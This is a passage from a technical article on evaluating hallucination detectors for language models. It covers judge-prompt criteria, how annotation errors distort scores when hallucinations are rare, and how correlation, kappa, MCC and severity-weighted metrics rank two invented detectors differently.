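GPT-5.4 labelled 86% of the answers as hallucinated with the faithfulness prompt and 48% with the correctness prompt, close to the human figure of 45%. Switching the criterion therefore changed the prevalence more than any choice of cut-point in HalOmi could.

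The faithfulness labels count as errors here only because the human labels are based on factual correctness. Faithfulness is usually the right standard when a model summarizes a document, but it's a problem if a judge applies it to a benchmark meant to measure factual correctness.

Two further tests support the explanation that true additions caused most of the false alarms. The correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so Valjakka and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with a structured faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt. Only the criterion made a detectable difference. They also removed the additional details from a set of answers, and the false positive rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

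Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels with both prompts, so two strong models can interpret the same vague instruction very differently. Llama-3-8B passed a check on simple cases, which suggests it could follow the correctness rule, but it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations in the real answers.

Older automatic methods can be even worse. One common approach uses a model trained on logical inference to check whether the answer follows from the reference. With the usual threshold, its kappa was at most 0.05, because short references almost never imply every detail of a full-sentence answer.

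A graded or multi-way label can keep the two criteria separate. FaithBench's "benign" label lets users of the data decide whether true but unsupported content counts as a hallucination, a decision the benchmark's builders make for them when the label is yes-or-no.

### Label errors matter most when hallucinations are rare

Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are actually hallucinated, a prevalence of 3%. Annotators find all 30 but also mislabel 2% of the 970 clean outputs, about 19, as hallucinated. The dataset then has 49 positive labels, and 39% of them are wrong.

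A perfect detector would flag only the 30 real hallucinations. Measured against the labels, it would miss 19, so its recall would be 61% and its MCC 0.77. It could raise these scores only by copying the annotators' mistakes. Its accuracy would still be 98%, so that metric barely reflects the problem.

| True prevalence | Positive labels that are wrong | MCC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 0.97 |
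| 10% | 15% | 0.91 |
| 3% | 39% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 66% | 0.57 |

Overlooking real hallucinations does much less damage than marking clean outputs as hallucinations. If the annotators marked no clean outputs by mistake but overlooked 2% of the real hallucinations, a perfect detector would have an MCC of 0.99 at 3% prevalence, and it would still have 0.89 if they overlooked a fifth of them. Rechecking every positive label is therefore an efficient way to improve such a dataset, since in the example it means rereading 49 outputs instead of 1,000.

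A majority vote among three annotators helps too. If each wrongly marks 2% of the clean outputs, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.1% of them. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because some clean outputs look suspicious to everyone.

Agreement coefficients partly reflect this problem. If two annotators each find 90% of the hallucinations and wrongly mark 2% of the clean outputs, again independently, their kappa is 0.80 when 30% of the outputs are hallucinated but 0.51 when 3% are. A larger share of their positive labels is wrong in the second case, although they are just as careful.

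The "at least one" rule can multiply label errors, because one wrongly marked sentence can change the label of the whole response. If 2% of clean sentences are wrongly marked, about 18% of clean ten-sentence responses would be labelled as hallucinated.

### How noisy labels changed the scores on TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tests how label errors affect real detectors. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three language models to questions about supplied articles. The articles are up to 94,000 characters long.

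Annotators marked each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (making no claim relevant to the question). The whole answer then took its strictest sentence label, and "contradicted" and "not mentioned" both became "hallucinated". This gave 1,123 hallucinated answers, or 35%. The rule is so strict that an answer can count as hallucinated because of a true detail. In one example from the guidelines, an answer correctly calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, but the article only calls him Docter, so the expected label is "not mentioned". Chen and colleagues are releasing the sentence labels so that others can combine them differently.

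Labelling was hard even after two rounds of training. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per sentence in the first stage, then dropped the weakest annotators and collected three per sentence after that. Where three people judged a case independently, their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.46.

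By comparison, annotators of the speech transcripts in HALAS had a kappa of 0.87. They only had to listen to a short recording and mark words that didn't correspond to anything in it. Kappa values from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but a narrow definition and a short source probably make agreement much easier.

Chen and colleagues then scored five detectors against the clean labels and against several sets of labels they had deliberately made worse. The table gives F1 for four of these sets. In "one annotator's errors", they replaced final labels with those of randomly chosen annotators who had disagreed. In "random flips", they reversed 15% of the labels at random.

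| Detector | Clean labels | Labels from a language model | One annotator's errors | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.611 |
| Claude as judge | 0.694 | – | 0.680 | 0.609 |
| Claude as judge, with examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.613 |
| Claude as judge, optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.664 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.620 |

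Chen and colleagues scored four detectors on labels from a language model. Only 75% of the labels were right, yet using them raised F1 for all four detectors, while accuracy rose only for the two judges. The F1 of the judge with examples rose from 0.69 to 0.93. This judge evidently makes many of the same mistakes as the model that produced the labels, so the mistakes they share count as correct answers. A developer who saw only the higher score might think hallucination detection was nearly solved.

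Randomly flipping labels lowered every score and reversed part of the ranking. The fine-tuned model had the lowest F1 on clean labels and the highest after the flips. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but so are many of the differences papers base their rankings on.

Errors from individual annotators barely changed F1. Chen and colleagues suggest that these errors fall on difficult answers, where detectors make mistakes in both directions that roughly cancel. Accuracy still fell, from 0.757 to 0.710 for the consistency check, so the stable F1 doesn't mean the labels were harmless.

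Hallucinations are too common in TRIVIA+ to show how the same label noise would affect a dataset where they are rare. When 35% of the examples are positive, flipping 15% of the labels makes about a quarter of the positive labels wrong. If only 3% were positive, the same flipping would make 85% of the positive labels wrong.

### Can language models grade severity?

Grading by hand is expensive, so some researchers use a language model instead. In HALAS, people decided what was hallucinated, but GPT-4o mini graded the severity of each hallucination five times, and the majority grade became the label. The five runs agreed with a kappa above 0.79.

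That figure shows that GPT-4o mini grades consistently, but not that people would give the same grades. All five runs use the same model and prompt, so they can repeat the same mistake. The human kappa of 0.87 measures agreement on whether something is a hallucination, not on how bad it is.

The grades may be unreliable. Barański and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini as a detector on transcripts from one of the systems, Whisper large v3. Even with the correct transcript, it found only 63% of the hallucinations, and 70% of its flags were false alarms. Grading a known hallucination is a different and perhaps easier task, so the grades may be better than these results suggest. The finding that moderate hallucinations are the rarest could still come from a bias in the grader rather than from the transcripts.

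Bai and colleagues found that stronger models also struggle with finer distinctions. When GPT-5 had to choose among the six error types and "no error", its average accuracy was 49%, compared with 14% for guessing. It recognized only 41% of the error-free claims. These labels describe types of error rather than degrees of severity, but grading severity also requires choosing among several similar labels.

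Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human ones before treating them as correct, and making sure the human annotators use the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure. To check severity labels, the human set would need enough examples of each level. A random sample of 200 HalOmi translations would contain only about 15 full hallucinations, so it would be better to draw a fixed number from each level.

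## How can graded labels be scored without collapsing them?

Several scoring methods keep the severity levels, but which of two detectors scores better can depend on the method. Suppose annotators and two detectors grade the same 20 outputs on a four-level scale.

| Annotators' label | Outputs | Grades from detector A | Grades from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11 none, 1 small | 11 none, 1 small |
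| Small | 4 | 3 none, 1 small | 4 small |
| Partial | 2 | 1 small, 1 partial | 2 partial |
| Full | 2 | 2 full | 1 none, 1 full |

Detector A makes five mistakes, each off by one level. Detector B makes only two, but one is labeling a full hallucination as clean. Scoring methods differ mainly in how heavily they weight that mistake.

### MCC at each cut-point

The simplest method is to apply the binary metric at several thresholds. We convert both the labels and the grades to yes or no at "small", then "partial", then "full", and calculate MCC each time.

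| Lowest level that counts as "yes" | Positive cases | Caught by A | Caught by B | MCC of A | MCC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Partial | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Full | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Both detectors raise one false alarm at the lowest cut-point and none at the other two. B is better at detecting any hallucination, and A is better at detecting the worst ones. Each detector has one miss in the middle row, but A graded a partial hallucination as small, while B graded a full one as clean.

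The three MCC values for one detector aren't comparable, because MCC depends on prevalence, which falls from 40% to 10% down the table. Averaging them would put A slightly ahead, at 0.81 to 0.77, but would give the two full hallucinations as much weight as all eight hallucinations together. A detector with a continuous score also needs a separate threshold for each cut-point.

### Rank correlation

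Kendall's tau-b is a correlation based on pairs of outputs. It measures how consistently the output with the more severe label also has the higher grade. The 20 outputs form 190 pairs.

| Pairs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and grades in the same order | 77 | 94 |
| Labels and grades in opposite orders | 3 | 7 |
| Labels differ, grades tie | 36 | 15 |
| Labels tie, grades differ | 15 | 12 |
| Both tie | 59 | 62 |

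The formula is

tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √(pairs with different labels × pairs with different grades)

For A, 116 pairs have different labels and 95 have different grades, so tau-b is 74 / √(116 × 95) = 0.70. For B it is 87 / √(116 × 113) = 0.76.

With yes-or-no labels and decisions, tau-b is the same as MCC. A pair is in the same order when it combines a true positive with a true negative, so there are TP × TN such pairs. A pair is in opposite orders when it combines a false positive with a false negative, which gives FP × FN pairs. There are (TP + FN)(TN + FP) pairs with different labels and (TP + FP)(TN + FN) pairs with different decisions. Putting these counts into the tau-b formula gives MCC.

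Pearson's and Spearman's correlations also reduce to MCC. Pearson's does so by definition, as an earlier section showed. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, and replacing a two-valued variable with its ranks only rescales it, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

With four levels, the three coefficients differ. Spearman's correlation is 0.74 for A and 0.76 for B, so B is ahead, as it is with tau-b. Pearson's correlation, with the levels numbered 0 to 3, is 0.88 for A and 0.73 for B, so A is ahead.

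Rank-based scoring gives B's serious mistake little weight. The full hallucination that B missed appears in 18 pairs with different labels, and a small hallucination appears in 16, so missing either one lowers the score by about the same amount. HalOmi's severity-ranking score counts the same pairs, so it also penalizes the two misses about equally.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) objects to ranking measures for this reason and instead correlates the differences between pairs of scores. Over all pairs in a single set of outputs, this equals Pearson's correlation, so A would score higher.

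Pearson's correlation requires someone to decide how far apart the levels are. If the levels are scored as 0, 1, 3 and 10, A's correlation rises to 0.98 and B's falls to 0.68. Tau-b and Spearman's correlation avoid this decision, but only by ignoring how much worse one level is than another.

### What to do about ties

Graded labels produce many ties, and how ties are handled can determine which detector ranks first. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied this in *Ties Matter* for metrics that score translations. In their English-to-German data, 53% of the pairs had tied human scores, mostly because both translations had no errors. Metrics that output decimal numbers tied on at most about 1% of pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality score, tied on 70%.

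GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first of 18 metrics by tau-b but 15th under an older variant of Kendall's tau that treats a metric's tie as an error whenever the human scores differ. Another metric with many ties, MaTESe, rose from −0.46 to about 0.15 on that variant when Deutsch and colleagues broke its ties at random. These results make it more plausible that HalOmi's severity-ranking score put language models at a disadvantage in the comparison with BLASER-QE.

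Tau-b is undefined if all the labels or all the grades are equal, and evaluators who average it over groups usually drop those groups. A metric can then gain by giving equal scores to every translation of a difficult sentence, because that sentence no longer counts. MaTESe had a higher average tau-b than Metric-X, which gives decimal scores, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 source sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead, at 0.296 to 0.281. Hallucination benchmarks would often have this problem, since all the outputs for a given source may well be free of hallucinations.

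Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the metric orders correctly or correctly treats as tied. This is (77 + 59) / 190 = 0.72 for detector A and (94 + 62) / 190 = 0.82 for detector B.

Pairwise accuracy is unfair to detectors that never produce exact ties. If we add a different random amount between 0 and 0.3 to each of B's grades, the scores remain almost as informative, but B's pairwise accuracy drops to about 0.53 because the 62 pairs it had correctly tied no longer count as correct.

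Tie calibration is the remedy. It has three steps.

1. Choose a margin, ε, and treat two outputs as tied if their scores differ by less than ε.
2. Calculate pairwise accuracy with those ties.
3. Repeat this for every difference that occurs between two scores, and keep the ε that gives the highest accuracy.

For the altered version of B, an ε of 0.3 restores the original grades and an accuracy of 0.82.

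The best ε depends on the data. For one metric, taking ε from the previous year's English-to-German data changed pairwise accuracy by only about 2%, but ε transferred poorly for Chinese to English, where the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore choose ε on the test set, which treats all metrics alike but makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

When hallucinations are rare, pairwise accuracy has a bigger problem, which ordinary accuracy shares. Most pairs consist of two clean outputs, so a detector that gives every output the same score gets most pairs right. In HalOmi's English-to-Russian data, only 713 of the 10,585 pairs have different labels, so such a detector would have a pairwise accuracy of 93%.

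Tie calibration can hide the problem. Suppose the invented set has 120 clean outputs instead of 12, and each detector still grades one in twelve of them as small. B's pairwise accuracy is then 0.84, below the 0.88 of a detector that labels every output clean. Calibration raises B to 0.92 by treating grades one level apart as equal, so it no longer distinguishes a clean output from a small hallucination.

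Deutsch and colleagues note that accuracy can hide an imbalance between tied and untied pairs, and suggest reporting the two groups separately. Of the pairs with different labels in the original 20 outputs, detector A orders 66% correctly and detector B 81%. A detector that gives every output the same score gets 0%.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Weighted kappa is Cohen's kappa with partial credit for near misses. The quadratic version penalizes each error by the square of the distance between label and grade, so calling a full hallucination clean carries nine times the penalty of calling a small one clean. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives the standard definition.

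1. Number the levels from 0 to 3 and square the difference between each output's label and its grade.
2. Average the squares. A's five small mistakes add up to 5, or 0.25 per output. B's two mistakes add up to 1 + 9 = 10, or 0.50 per output.
3. Calculate the average expected by chance, if the detector gave out the same grades in random order. It is 1.98 for A and 1.76 for B.
4. Divide the observed average by the expected one and subtract the result from 1.

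A scores 0.87 and B scores 0.72. (The standard definition also divides each square by 9, the largest possible value, but this cancels in the last step.)

Quadratic weighted kappa is closely related to Pearson's correlation. It equals

2 × covariance / (variance of labels + variance of grades + (difference of means)²)

Quadratically weighted kappa equals Pearson's correlation when the labels and the detector's grades have the same mean and variance. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero, so a detector that consistently grades too harshly gets a lower kappa but not a lower correlation.

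The ranking here depends on the use of quadratic weights. Linear weights give a mistake one penalty point for each level it spans, so A gets 5 points and B gets 4. Linear weighted kappa is 0.73 for A and 0.78 for B, which now puts B ahead. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) reports that several statisticians have criticized quadratic weights, and that weighted kappa loses information whatever the weights.

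Kappa also changes with prevalence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that a shift in class proportions can alter both the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance, so their ratio may change. With 120 clean outputs instead of 12 and the same error rates, A's quadratic kappa falls from 0.87 to 0.77 and B's from 0.72 to 0.66.

Gwet's AC2 is an agreement coefficient that can use the same quadratic weights but estimates chance agreement differently. *PrivDev* (2026), which maps data types in software to a privacy vocabulary, describes it as robust to prevalence. That may make it useful for comparing annotators, but it is a poor score for detectors. By Gwet's formula, a detector that calls everything clean would get 0.75 on the 20 outputs and 0.97 on the enlarged set, although its quadratic weighted kappa would be 0 on both.

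### Multi-class MCC

MCC can also be extended to four levels directly. Each label becomes a row of four numbers, with a 1 for the level that applies and a 0 for the others, and each grade does too. The multi-class MCC is the correlation between these two tables. For n outputs, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, give it as

(n × correct grades − S) / √((n² − sum of squared label totals) × (n² − sum of squared grade totals))

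where S multiplies each level's label total by its grade total and adds up the results. A has 15 correct grades and an S of 186, so its score is 114 / √(232 × 190) = 0.54. B has 18 correct grades and scores 0.83.

Multi-class MCC ignores the order of the levels. If B had graded the full hallucination it missed as partial instead of clean, its multi-class MCC would rise only from 0.83 to 0.84, while its quadratic weighted kappa would rise from 0.72 to 0.95. Multi-class MCC is therefore better suited to error types, which have no order, than to severity.

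The lowest possible MCC also varies. A binary detector that gets everything wrong has an MCC of −1, but Gösgens and colleagues give two examples with three classes where every prediction is wrong and the MCC is −0.5 in one and −0.6 in the other.

### Can an extra error raise MCC?

Opitz lists MCC among the metrics that can rise when a classifier makes more errors. In the example, a classifier sorts items into three classes, x, y and z. It gets 12 of 56 items right and has an MCC of 0. When ten more items of class y are added and the classifier wrongly labels all of them z, its MCC rises to 0.07.

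This happens because the numerator, n × correct − S, grows by 9 with each added error. Each error increases n by 1, so n × correct grows by 12, the number of correct predictions. S grows by 3, which is the number of items that really belong to z (1) plus the number of times the classifier predicts y (2).

This can't happen with two classes. An extra false positive adds TP + TN to n × correct and (TP + FN) + (TN + FN) to S. The second amount is at least as large as the first, so the numerator can't grow.

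The denominator does grow, which could in principle pull a negative MCC up toward zero, so it needs checking too. Write N for TP × TN − FP × FN. The derivative of MCC with respect to FP has the same sign as

−FN − (N / 2) × (1 / (TP + FP) + 1 / (TN + FP))

If N is zero or positive, this is at most zero. If N is negative, its absolute value is at most FP × FN, and each of the two fractions is at most 1 / FP. The second part then adds at most FN, which the first part cancels. Swapping FP and FN gives the same result for an extra false negative.

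Opitz's proof relies on confusion matrices in which MCC is zero and the number of correct predictions exceeds the two totals that make S grow. Such matrices exist only with three or more classes. The paper is about multi-class evaluation, so its proof is sound, but its summary table omits the exception for binary MCC.

Gösgens and colleagues report that turning a correct prediction into a wrong one never raises MCC when there are two classes. In their three-class example, however, such a change raises it from 0.400 to 0.411. An added error can raise Cohen's kappa even with two classes, at least when the classifier is worse than chance.

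This problem can affect multi-class MCC on four severity levels, but not MCC at each cut-point, which is binary. The score is low in both published examples, so the risk may be greatest for weak detectors.

### Severity weights

Severity weights are numbers that represent how bad each level is. Translation evaluators use them in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which experts mark each error and its severity. A common version gives 1 penalty point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

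*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar scale, the MediHall Score. A correct statement scores 1.0, a minor hallucination 0.8 and a catastrophic one, such as a misidentified organ, 0.0. Three other levels score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One of these is for hallucinations induced by a misleading prompt, so it is defined by cause rather than degree of harm.

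A medical report's score is the average of its sentence scores. A ten-sentence report therefore gets 0.9 whether it has one catastrophic error or five minor ones. A doctor would probably not consider those reports equally safe.

Averaging can also make an output look better because it contains another error. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, score errors in image descriptions as 1, 2 or 3 and average over the errors in each response. A response with one major error scores 3, but adding a minor error would lower its score to 2. They used these scores mainly to train models and warn that the scale is not a calibrated measure of real-world risk. Using the sum or maximum instead of the average would prevent an extra error from lowering the score.

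Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, measure how often models hallucinate separately from how severe the hallucinations are. They asked models about details that were deliberately missing from images. People decided whether each answer was a hallucination, and GPT-4o-mini rated its severity from 1 to 5, based on how confident and specific the unsupported content was. Reporting both measures lets readers tell whether a model hallucinates less often or just less severely.

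The weights these schemes use to score a model's output can also be applied to the hallucinations a detector misses. This extends the expected cost from an earlier section, which weighted every miss equally. Suppose any grade above "none" counts as a flag. A then misses three small hallucinations, and B misses one full one.

| Penalty for missing a small / partial / full hallucination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
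| 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 / 2 / 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 / 5 / 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 / 3 / 10 | 3 | 10 |

Each detector also raises one false alarm, which adds the same amount to both totals. B is better if missing a full hallucination is less than three times as bad as missing a small one, and A is better if it is more than three times as bad. Publishing this break-even ratio is more useful than a total based on one set of weights, because readers can compare the ratio with their own view of the harm. With a two-level clinical scale, such as the one Asgari and colleagues use to classify hallucinations as major or minor, a single ratio is always enough to work out which of two detectors has the more harmful misses.

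*Weighted MCC* (2025) defines a version of MCC, for two or more classes, in which every item has its own weight. If partial and full hallucinations have a weight of 5 and all other items a weight of 1, A's binary MCC at the lowest cut-point rises from 0.58 to 0.77 and B's falls from 0.79 to 0.67, so A now ranks above B.

The paper also proves that small changes in the weights change the score only by a limited amount. This helps if the weights are roughly known, but going from 1 to 5 isn't a small change. Weighting also changes the effective prevalence. Hallucinations are 40% of the 20 outputs but 67% of the total weight, so weighted and unweighted MCCs aren't directly comparable.

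### Scoring against soft labels

Soft labels, the shares of annotators who found a hallucination, also lose information when a majority vote turns them into yes or no.

The SHROOM competition, run by Mickus and colleagues, scored detectors by their accuracy against the majority label and by Spearman's correlation between the detector's stated probability of a hallucination and the share of annotators who saw one. Its multilingual successor in 2025, Mu-SHROOM, required detectors to identify the hallucinated characters. It measured overlap with the annotators' markings as the number of characters both had marked divided by the number either had marked. It also correlated the detector's probability for each character with the share of annotators who had marked it.

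Suppose five annotators voted on each of the 20 invented outputs. All five flagged every partial or full hallucination, and three flagged each small one. Two flagged the clean output that both detectors wrongly flagged, and nobody flagged the other clean outputs. A detector's flag counts as a probability of 1, and no flag counts as 0.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 80% | 90% |
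| Spearman's correlation with the shares | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Mean squared difference from the shares (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

B does better on both of SHROOM's scores, but A has the lower squared error. The annotators were split on the outputs A missed, so each has a squared error of only 0.6² = 0.36. B missed a hallucination that all five annotators saw, which has a squared error of 1.

Squared error is lowest when a detector's probability equals the share of annotators who marked a hallucination, so it rewards intermediate probabilities where annotators disagree. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order, so halving all of a detector's probabilities would not change it, although the probabilities would no longer match the shares.

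### When the top level has only a handful of items

The invented set has only two full hallucinations, and B missed one of them. The last column shows what B would have scored if it had graded that output correctly. In the penalty row, each false alarm or missed small hallucination counts as 1, and any other miss counts as 5.

| Score | A | B | B with the missed output found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, cut at "small" | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
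| MCC, cut at "full" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Multi-class MCC | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Penalty (lower is better) | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Squared error on soft labels (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Every comparison that A wins depends on a single output. If B really finds half of all full hallucinations, it would catch both in one out of four tests of this size, and would then match or beat A on every score.

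Even in the set with 120 clean outputs, finding the missed hallucination would raise B's quadratic weighted kappa from 0.66 to 0.85, because that one mistake accounts for nearly half of B's squared disagreement. Multi-class MCC would rise only from 0.58 to 0.65. It is steadier because it gives the worst hallucinations no extra weight, so we can learn little from its stability about how well a detector finds them.

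Balanced accuracy averages the recall on each level, so small classes also have a more than proportional influence on it, as Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020) point out in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*. With four levels and only two full hallucinations, each of those two outputs accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score, however many clean outputs the set contains.

Methods that give the most weight to severe cases produce the least certain scores when those cases are few. For example, A found 2 of 2 full hallucinations, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 16% to 100%. B found 1 of 2, so its interval is 1% to 99%.
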